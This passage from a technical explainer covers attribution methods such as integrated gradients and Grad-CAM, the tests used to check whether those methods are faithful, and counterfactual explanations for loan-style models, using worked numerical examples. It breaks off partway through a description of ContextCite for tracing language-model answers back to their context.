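The attributions add up to f(a) − f(r), a property called completeness. At each step along the path, the change in the output is the sum of every feature's derivative times its movement, so adding up the steps gives the whole difference. Computers approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, which a user can check by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(a) − f(r). Completeness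 does not determine how the total is divided among the features.

In the loan example, income falls from 6 to 4 along the path while savings fall from 5 to 1:

| | Derivative | Average along the path | Distance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 + s, from 8 down to 4 | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| Savings | x, from 6 down to 4 | 5 | −4 | −20 |

These are also the Shapley values. The Shapley calculation averages the effect of income at two levels of savings, 5 and 1, while integrated gradients average it over every level from 5 to 1. The effect of income changes in proportion to savings, so both averages equal the effect at the midpoint, 3. For a single reference input, the two methods agree whenever the formula is a sum of products and no product contains the same feature twice.

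Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ if one feature enters a product with a higher power than another. For a score of x²s, where x is income and s is savings, and a reference of zero, integrated gradients give income two thirds of the credit and savings one third, while Shapley values give each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues offer a starker example, the minimum of two numbers. Suppose a bank rates income and savings separately and uses the lower rating as its score. An applicant has ratings of 1 for income and 3 for savings, and the reference has 0 for both. Income is the lower rating all along the path, so integrated gradients give it all the credit and savings none, even though this applicant would score zero without savings. Shapley values give each a half, because the score stays at zero until both ratings have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between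 the two answers somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, have uniqueness theorems. The 2017 paper argued that they are the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Later researchers found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. These results do not determine which reference input a user should choose.

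Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that the network scores near zero and that contains no signal, such as a black image. But with a black reference, the factor aᵢ − rᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, however much the network relies on that pixel. If a network recognised a skin tumour by its black centre, the map would leave the centre blank. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, the average of the data and random training examples. Each can produce a different map.

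Integrated gradients have still exposed faults in networks. They showed that a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a map that lacks pixel-level detail but is much easier to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The method uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects and the feature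 maps still show where those parts are.

1. Run the image through the network and save the feature maps A¹, …, Aᴷ from the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class, such as "tiger cat", and compute the derivative of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over each map's cells. The average, αₖ, is the weight of map k.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add them up, and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
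5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as a heat map.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a square about 16 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. Many newer networks end in a 7 × 7 grid, with squares 32 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid produces smooth contours but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map finds the cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. Similarly, a doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch over the corner of a chest X-ray whether the network responded to the shoulder or to lettering printed beside it. Step 4 also removes all evidence against the class.

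Guided Grad-CAM recovers the detail by multiplying the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back. The resulting image shows stripes and pointed ears.

The averaging in step 3 causes a less visible problem. Take a network with one feature map of two cells, whose class score is the sum of each cell's value times its derivative:

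| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 3 |
| Derivative of the class score | 5 | −1 |
| Actual contribution to the score | 10 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM, using the average derivative of 2 | 4 | 6 |

Cell B lowered the class score, but Grad-CAM highlights it more than the cell that produced the prediction. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix this by multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient instead of the average gradient, as in the third row. They prove that if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, which takes a weighted sum of all the cells, their method, HiResCAM, highlights exactly the locations that raise the score. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same result in ResNets and other networks that average each feature map before that layer. Neither method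 has a guarantee for other CNNs.

Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers pairs of maps from a network where the two methods differ. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Anyone choosing between methods by appearance could easily pick the less faithful one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews the many later variants and finds none that guarantees faithfulness, high resolution, low computing requirements and use on any model together.

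### Why a heat map needs its own test

When a heat map highlights the background, either the network is using the background or the explanation is wrong. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out that a person looking at the map cannot tell which. They found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and report that the field still has no standard protocol.

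One popular metric scores an attribution map by how well it overlaps the object in the picture. Draelos and Carin reject it as a test of faithfulness. They are right, because the metric is valid only if the network relies on the object, which is what the map is meant to help us find out. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and gets a poor score.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

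A deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

Both tests assume that confidence changes because information was removed or restored. But a photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may lose confidence because the picture is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and it was one reason they turned to axioms.

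Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters in a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They scored each deletion test by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. With black fill, removing patches in random order scored 0.355, and six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so by that test the methods were hardly better than chance. They then removed patches by making the network skip them, which is possible because it is a transformer. Random order now scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336.

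They also report that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. The top-ranked method changes, but the two methods involved have overlapping confidence intervals, so this is weak evidence. Nearly all the differences between methods disappear under black fill, which is much more convincing. Their network was right on only 57% of test scans, but a faithful map should describe a mediocre network as accurately as a good one.

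### Removing pixels and retraining

Edited images differ from those the network was trained on. To avoid this mismatch, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images as well, training a new network on the result, and measuring how far accuracy fell. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking on this test.

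The retrained network's accuracy, however, shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to predict the label, not whether the original network used the removed ones. Suppose a hospital's scans have its name in one corner and its logo in another, and the original network uses only the name. A faithful attribution ranks the name first. When the name is removed, the new network learns to use the logo, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful attribution fails the test. Fixed fill values can also leak information, since a blacked-out region in the shape of a bird still shows that there was a bird, so later researchers developed replacement values that blend in with the image.

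### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a much weaker requirement, that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of several image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the original ones. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

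| Method | When the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed: passed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed: passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changed: failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changed: failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Signs scrambled, but the map looked similar: mixed |

The failures were embarrassing because these maps had looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, an image filter with no trained model, and found the two strikingly similar. The crisp outline of a bird in such a map comes from the photograph, so it does not show that the network has recognised the bird.

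Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the input's difference from the reference. With a black reference, the bird's shape shows through even if the gradients are random. The correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. A user who sees a map of only the sizes, a common display, would notice little difference.

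The test assumes that a trained network and a random one should produce different maps for the image being tested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) challenged this assumption. If a photograph contains a single object, both networks' maps may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test, because their maps highlighted the deciding object and differed from those of a random network. The 2018 failures therefore depend partly on the images, and the test gives no clear reason to prefer one of these two methods to the other.

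Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation dropped to near zero after the first layer was randomised. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its network's maps change greatly when the blocks are given random weights.

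Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random image would also pass.

### Planting a known cause

The most direct test of an attribution method is to build a case where the right answer is known. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a CNN that by design cannot use the lower part of the image, so any attribution to that region is a mistake. Most Grad-CAM-type methods still gave it positive scores.

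This result is hard to explain away, because the network's structure guarantees what it uses. Using Yona and Greenfeld's images requires the less certain assumption that a network which predicts the label well must be using the object that determines it. In both cases, we also have to assume that a method's behaviour on an artificial case carries over to real ones. Failure on the simple case is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that finds a planted digit could still miss a faint difference between two hospitals' scanners.

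### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from when image networks were CNNs. Vision transformers, which now dominate the field, cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them through a process called attention. By the last layer, the numbers stored for one patch can depend on the whole image, so a high value there does not necessarily mean that the network used that part of the image.

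Nishankar and colleagues tested their 13 methods on 1,000 photographs and eight networks, one CNN and seven transformers of different designs. They first measured how often the highest point of each map fell inside a box around the object. The rankings of the methods correlated only weakly between networks, at 0.35 on average. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box 98% of the time on the CNN but 55% on one version of EfficientViT, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. That is below the roughly 61% expected from a random point.

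This measures overlap with the object rather than faithfulness, and the network might have used the background. But integrated gradients and LIME each hit the box 90% of the time on the same network and images, so it is more likely that Grad-CAM failed. Using a box also inflates every method's score. When the researchers traced the object's exact outline and measured the share of attribution inside it, none of the six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods they checked exceeded 60% on any network.

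Their direct measure of faithfulness was less useful. It correlates the attributions with the changes in output when groups of pixels are altered, and every method averaged between −0.07 and 0.09. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The researchers used 20 alterations per image instead of the software's default of 100, so a longer run might show a difference.

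The name "Grad-CAM" is ambiguous for a transformer, which has no last convolutional layer. A researcher has to decide which layer to use, which of its several sets of numbers to treat as feature maps, and how to weight them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible maps for one image and one standard network. Some highlight the object, some highlight its surroundings, and some are nearly blank. Of the 175 papers they examined that apply such methods to transformers, 58% cited only methods designed for CNNs, and about 15% justified their version or cited work that had adapted the method to transformers. A researcher who tries several versions and publishes the most convincing map has selected, perhaps unintentionally, the one that best matches what people expect the network to look at.

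## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the output

Attributions divide a score among the features, and the division depends on a reference input and other settings that a loan applicant never sees. A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. Anyone who can query the bank's model can, for example, submit the applicant's form with $4,500 in savings instead of $1,000 and see whether the model approves it. But the model would approve a huge number of forms. Someone has to define which change is "smallest", and different definitions lead to quite different advice.

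### Wachter's objective

Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs fit the labels. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target. For an original input a, a target output t and a candidate counterfactual c, they solve

min over c, max over λ: λ · (f(c) − t)² + d(a, c).

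The first term penalizes missing the target, and d is the distance between the candidate and the original. λ weights that penalty relative to the distance.

As a first choice of distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(a, c) = Σ |aₖ − cₖ| / MADₖ.

The MAD of savings is the median of the gaps between each customer's savings and the median savings. If five customers have savings of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 40 (in thousands of dollars), the median is 5, the gaps are 4, 2, 0, 4 and 35, and the MAD is 4. If the richest customer had a hundred times as much, the MAD would still be 4, but the standard deviation would be more than a hundred times as large. Dividing a change by the feature's MAD makes the change count for less in a feature that varies a lot between customers.

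Suppose that the bank's MADs are 2 for income ($20,000) and 4 for savings ($4,000). The target is a score of 30. For each value of λ, the input that minimises the objective leaves income at $40,000 and changes only savings:

| λ | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1,000 | 16 |
| 0.01 | $3,719 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | $4,422 | 29.7 |
| 1 | $4,492 | 29.97 |

When λ is tiny, the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for changing anything. As λ grows, savings approach $4,500 and the score approaches 30 from below. In practice, the program solves for c, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The bank should then round the savings figure up, since an applicant with $4,492 would still be refused.

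The program finds each minimum with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, which follows the slope of the objective downhill. The optimiser can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result. It needs the model's derivatives, although the person who receives the explanation doesn't need to see inside the model. Models built from decision trees have no useful derivatives, so developers commonly use evolutionary methods instead, which repeatedly alter a population of candidate inputs and keep the best ones.

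### The distance measure decides the advice

With the MADs above, raising savings alone costs 3.5/4 = 0.875, and raising income alone to $75,000 costs 3.5/2 = 1.75. Any mixture of the two also costs more than 0.875, so the advice is to save $3,500 more. Other distances give other advice for the same applicant and the same formula:

| Distance | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-scaled, with MADs of 2 for income and 4 for savings | $40,000 (unchanged) | $4,500 |
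| MAD-scaled, with the two MADs swapped | $75,000 | $1,000 (unchanged) |
| Euclidean, in units of $10,000 and $1,000 | $54,800 | $2,480 |
| Euclidean, with both in dollars | $40,600 | $4,390 |

Euclidean distance squares the changes before adding them, so two medium changes add up to a shorter distance than one large one. In the stated units, raising income and savings by about 1.48 each gives a distance of 2.1, compared with 3.5 for changing only one of them. The last row uses different units for the same money, and the advice changes again. MAD scaling at least removes this dependence on units, because the MAD changes with them.

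Wachter and colleagues found that a poor choice of distance gave unrealistic counterfactuals on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for the model to predict an average grade for each student. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Plain Euclidean distance gave a counterfactual with an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With scaling by median absolute deviation (MAD), the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Plain distance treats a one-point change in either feature as equal, even though exam scores vary far more than grade averages.

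The search also returned values such as −0.4 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The fix was to run the search once with each permitted value and keep the counterfactual closer to the original input. For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals then changed race to white, which proves that the network's output for them depended on race.

MAD scaling is a sensible default, but it measures how much customers differ from one another, not how hard it is for one of them to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that the distance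 should reflect how much money, effort or time a change takes. That seems right, but the lender doesn't know this, and it differs from one applicant to the next.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model misclassify them. A few imperceptible changes to a photograph's pixels, for example, can make a network assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues concede that adversarial examples are, mathematically, counterfactuals.

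One difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is how they measure distance. Methods for adversarial examples mostly make tiny changes to a great many features. Imagine a score that adds up 100 equally weighted features and falls 10 points short. Raising every feature by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 1, while raising a single feature by 10 gives a distance of 10, so minimizing Euclidean distance changes all 100. Wachter's distance adds up absolute changes instead, which makes the two options equal. As soon as one feature has slightly more weight than the others, the smallest change is to that feature alone, which gives an explanation people can read.

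Counterfactuals also differ from adversarial examples in that a counterfactual is supposed to describe a possible situation. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could describe that space better. This is hardly a problem for a loan form with two entries, but it might be for a form with two hundred.

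### Several different answers

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it. An applicant with no money to spare can't save another $3,500 but might be able to work longer hours. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

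(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(a, cᵢ) − λ₂ · det K.

The first two terms correspond to Wachter's. The third, det K, rewards variety. It is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the loan example, a counterfactual that changes only savings and another that changes only income are 1.31 apart (DiCE averages the MAD-scaled changes over the features), so the determinant is 0.81.

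DiCE also replaces Wachter's squared penalty with a hinge loss, which is zero once the candidate is safely past the threshold. The squared penalty penalises overshooting the target as well as falling short, although an applicant would be happy with a score of 35.

The researchers tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets, covering income, bail, and two kinds of credit. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, meaning they changed the model's output, even when the researchers asked for ten at a time. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next-best method were invalid or duplicates. More varied sets had to include counterfactuals further from the original input. DiCE is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

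Some counterfactuals are bizarre as advice. A model placed a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education in the lower income group, and one counterfactual for her was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. This one describes the model accurately, but it also shows why most researchers place further requirements on counterfactuals.

### Few changes and plausible inputs

An explanation that changes two features is easier to understand, and probably to act on, than one that changes ten. Adding up absolute changes helps keep the number of changed features small, as the example with 100 features shows, but doesn't guarantee it. If the bank's MADs were 2 and 3 instead of 2 and 4, the nearest counterfactual would change both entries on the form. After its search, DiCE therefore resets slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, until another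 reset would reverse the new output.

To produce plausible counterfactuals, a method needs a description of what real inputs look like. The simplest approach limits each feature to its range in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did in a second experiment, on diabetes. This rules out a grade average of 8.4 but not an implausible combination of ordinary values, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate. Stricter methods restrict the search to regions where the training data are dense, or pull the candidate towards a prototype, a typical example of the target class.

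Stricter requirements can leave people without any explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a prototype method on three datasets. It found valid counterfactuals for fewer than half of the cases in each dataset, with 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity, and 25 of 60 heart patients. The method failed to find valid counterfactuals for the rest, though they must have existed, since each model assigned other inputs to the other classes.

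### Features that people cannot change

A person cannot act on a counterfactual explanation that requires them to be younger. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore limits each feature to a list of values that the person could actually move to. Age has no alternatives. A degree can go from "no" to "yes" but not back. The number of credit cards can fall from five to three, but it must remain a whole number. Each permitted change has a penalty, and an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, selects at most one change per feature to alter the model's output with the lowest total penalty.

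The solver returns either the smallest permitted change that leads to approval or a proof that none exists, in under a tenth of a second in the paper's experiments. The proof is the main advance, because when a slope-following search finds nothing, the applicant may have no way to get a loan, or the search may have failed. Suppose our applicant could raise income to at most $50,000 and savings to at most $2,000. The highest achievable score is then 5 · (3 + 2) = 25, so no permitted change leads to approval.

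Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles of the population. They then audited whole models instead of single decisions:

- On a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained several versions of a model that differed in how strongly training penalised the use of many features. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the penalty increased, and some people lost all recourse. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would fix this.
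- On a second credit dataset, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 with this model and 0.14 with a model that they had trained on everyone.

A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the first problem. But the method's guarantee holds only for linear models, and the user has to list the permitted changes correctly. The method suggested that a 28-year-old in the second dataset go from zero to one payment between 60 and 89 days late. That feature can change, and the researchers had marked it as changeable, but nobody should follow the advice.

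Making advice useful can also conflict with disclosing what influenced a decision. For one defendant whom a model had refused bail, DiCE produced a counterfactual that changed the defendant's race to white. If the developers keep the search from changing race, the defendant gets advice that is easier to act on but never learns that race mattered. Barocas and colleagues worry that such explanations could lead people to believe that their fate had been under their control. A bank or court could avoid this by running the search twice, once with unchangeable features held fixed to produce advice, and once with them free to vary to check whether they affect the decision.

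### Retraining

The nearest counterfactual lies at the model's threshold, so even a small change to the model can invalidate it. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and saving $3,500 takes time. If the coefficient of income in the bank's formula fell from 3 to 2.9 in the meantime, the applicant would return with $4,500 and score 29.6.

One solution is to require the new output from every model that retraining might plausibly produce. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state it as a constraint:

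minimise d(a, c) subject to f′(c) = the desired output for every f′ in the set of plausible models.

Suppose the bank expects the income coefficient to stay between 2.5 and 3.5. The worst case is 2.5, which gives 4 · (2.5 + s) = 30, so the applicant is advised to have $5,000 in savings. The extra $500 ensures that the advice holds across the whole range. It is hard to choose which set of possible models to guard against. If the set is too small, the guarantee covers few of the changes the bank might make, and if it is too large, the applicant has to do much more than necessary. No set protects against a recession that leads the bank to rebuild its model from scratch.

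### From feature changes to actions

So far each entry on the form has changed by itself, but in life one change often leads to another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual describes the state a person needs to reach but not how to reach it. They replace the smallest change in features with the *action* that takes the least effort. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another.

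Suppose that each extra $10,000 of income also adds $1,000 to this applicant's savings. In the units of the example:

1. Write savings as s = x + u, where u stands for everything else that affects savings. The applicant has x = 4 and s = 1, so u = −3.
2. Set income to a new value x and keep u the same. Savings become x − 3.
3. Calculate the score: 3x + x(x − 3) = x². It reaches 30 at x = 5.48.

A raise of about $14,800 is therefore enough, because the higher income would also increase savings to about $2,480. A bank that ignored this link and held savings at $1,000 would ask for a raise of $35,000, more than twice what is necessary.

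Advice that ignores causal links can also fail. If a job paying $75,000 is in another city and the move uses up the applicant's savings, the score is 7.5 · 3 = 22.5, and the bank refuses again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is certain to produce the intended form only if the changed features don't affect any others.

Somebody has to supply the causal relations, as with causal Shapley values. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out, since even experts struggle to say how age, number of pregnancies and body mass index affect one another, and a patient would struggle to follow the answer. Mothilal and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less work: generate counterfactuals without a causal model, then discard any that break known rules, such as one that adds a degree while lowering the person's age. This removes impossible advice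 but will not show that $14,800 is enough.

A more basic objection, from Barocas and colleagues, is that a change in a feature need not correspond to any particular action. For example, a model might use income and time in the current job, and its explanation for a refusal might be that the applicant needs to earn $5,000 more. The applicant could find a better-paid job, but this would reset time in the job to zero and might lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise would increase both features, so a raise of less than $5,000 might be enough. The explanation does not distinguish between these two actions. The applicant may not even know that the model uses time in the job, because a short explanation omits what must stay the same.

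Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that careless drafting is not the only cause of this gap. They prove that no explanation method can combine three properties one might want for every model: always giving an answer, mentioning only new values, and naming changes that guarantee a different output *whatever the other features are*. Nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the change works if everything else stays the same. In the loan example, savings of $4,500 lead to approval at an income of $40,000, but at $39,000 the score is 29.25, which is too low for approval.

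A bank can partly solve some of these problems by listing the features that must not change, offering several options, or building in a margin. But it can't easily find out whether an applicant is about to have a baby or needs the health insurance from their current job. Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting such information would improve the advice but seriously reduce applicants' privacy, and they doubt that lenders should have it.

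### How hard it is to find the smallest change

With d yes-or-no features, there are 2^d possible inputs, as many as the subsets in the Shapley formula. Whether a program can find the nearest counterfactual without trying a large share of them depends on the type of model. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, nearly all of which assume yes-or-no features:

| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
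|---|---|
| Single linear classifier, single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLU units (the standard kind) | NP-complete |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |

A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, including the NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

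Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, even approximating the best answer efficiently is impossible in general. For neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The proofs build a logic problem into the model so that only a solution to the problem produces the target output. An algorithm that always came within this factor of the best value would therefore also solve these logic problems, which are NP-hard.

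These theorems describe worst cases constructed from logic puzzles, and real models are not constructed that way. They also assume yes-or-no inputs, so they don't cover features such as income and savings. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored. Exact search can still be worth trying. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces an exact method for collections of decision trees, based on constraint programming, and compares it with three other exact methods on ten datasets.

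Still, the program often searches for the smallest change without proving that it has found it. If the bank tells someone to save another $6,000 when $3,500 would have been enough, that person can't tell from the explanation. Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for reasonable counterfactuals in most applications, and choosing a simpler type of model where finding the best counterfactual matters.

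### Do standard metrics match what people prefer?

Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods using automatic metrics, such as proximity (how far the new input is from the original) and sparsity (how many features differ). Both are easy to compute, but until recently few people had checked them against human judgement.

Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person saw 12 and judged, on a four-point scale, whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers compared the average ratings with seven metrics. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality. It compares the new input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its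 correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

Results varied by dataset. The variety of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, while no metric correlated significantly with ratings for heart disease. The researchers also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of metrics, using five kinds of model. On average, every kind did worse than guessing the mean.

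With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is good evidence that no metric can replace human ratings, but weak evidence about subtler relationships between the two. The participants were also rating explanations of other people's diagnoses, so they had no reason to care how difficult the changes would be.

In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 crowd workers to imagine being the applicant in 20 rejected loan applications. For each application, the workers picked which of two ways to gain approval they would rather follow. They chose the option with the better proximity 63.81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second metric, which weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought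 it was to change, matched their choices 36.29% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs for which the two metrics ranked the options differently, so these results don't show how often proximity matches people's preferences in general. The participants disagreed with the researchers, and with one another, about which changes are hard; one, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

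The main study therefore estimated weights for each person. In the first of two interviews, 41 participants chose between pairs of options for 25 rejected applications, and a statistical model used these choices to estimate how hard each person found each feature to change. In the second, they chose between new pairs in which one option had better plain proximity and the other had better proximity under their own weights. They chose the personalised option 80.2% of the time. Rounding made no difference; people were as willing to accept a monthly income of $5,257.29 as one of $5,500.

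Participants also had limits. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out income increases of more than 20%. Choudhury and colleagues' two-stage model first discards any option that exceeds one of a person's limits, then predicts that the person will choose the nearest remaining option under their own weights. It was right in 27 of 32 cases (84.4%), but its accuracy on new cases is probably lower, because the researchers based the model on the same interviews. They also recruited many of the participants through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and the participants were choosing between imaginary loans with five features.

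Even so, the gap between 64% and 80% is large enough to take seriously, though the figures come from different people and different pairs. A bank could use part of this result without any interviews or statistics by asking applicants which features they can change and by how much, then searching only within those limits.

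## Explaining the outputs of large language models

A loan model takes two figures and returns a score, whereas a large language model may take thousands of words and generate a page of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Attribution and counterfactual methods still apply, but someone first has to decide what counts as a feature and which number to explain. Users can also ask a language model why it gave its answer, which is easier than applying these methods and isn't possible with a loan model.

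### Features, outputs and the number of subsets

Sarpong and Commey say a feature can be a token, a sentence, a whole document, the developer's standing instructions or a worked example in the prompt. The choice depends on the use. Someone checking which passage of a medical report led to an answer will want sentences, while someone studying the tone of a review will want words.

The output must become a single number. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a question Q, is a product:

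p(R | C, Q) = Π p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Researchers usually hold the original response fixed and measure how the model's probability of producing it changes when they delete part of the context. This probability applies only to those exact words, so a shift to a paraphrase with the same meaning counts as a change.

A context of 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ subsets, about 3 × 10²⁹, which is too many to evaluate when each requires a run of a very large model. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based alternative, requires repeated passes, which Sarpong and Commey consider computationally prohibitive for a model with a trillion parameters.

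### Tracing an answer to its context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which sentences of the context caused a model to write a given statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a date wrong, that sentence caused the answer, but nothing in the context supports it.

1. Split the context into sentences and delete a random selection, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
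2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original statement. Convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat with new random deletions, for example 32 times.
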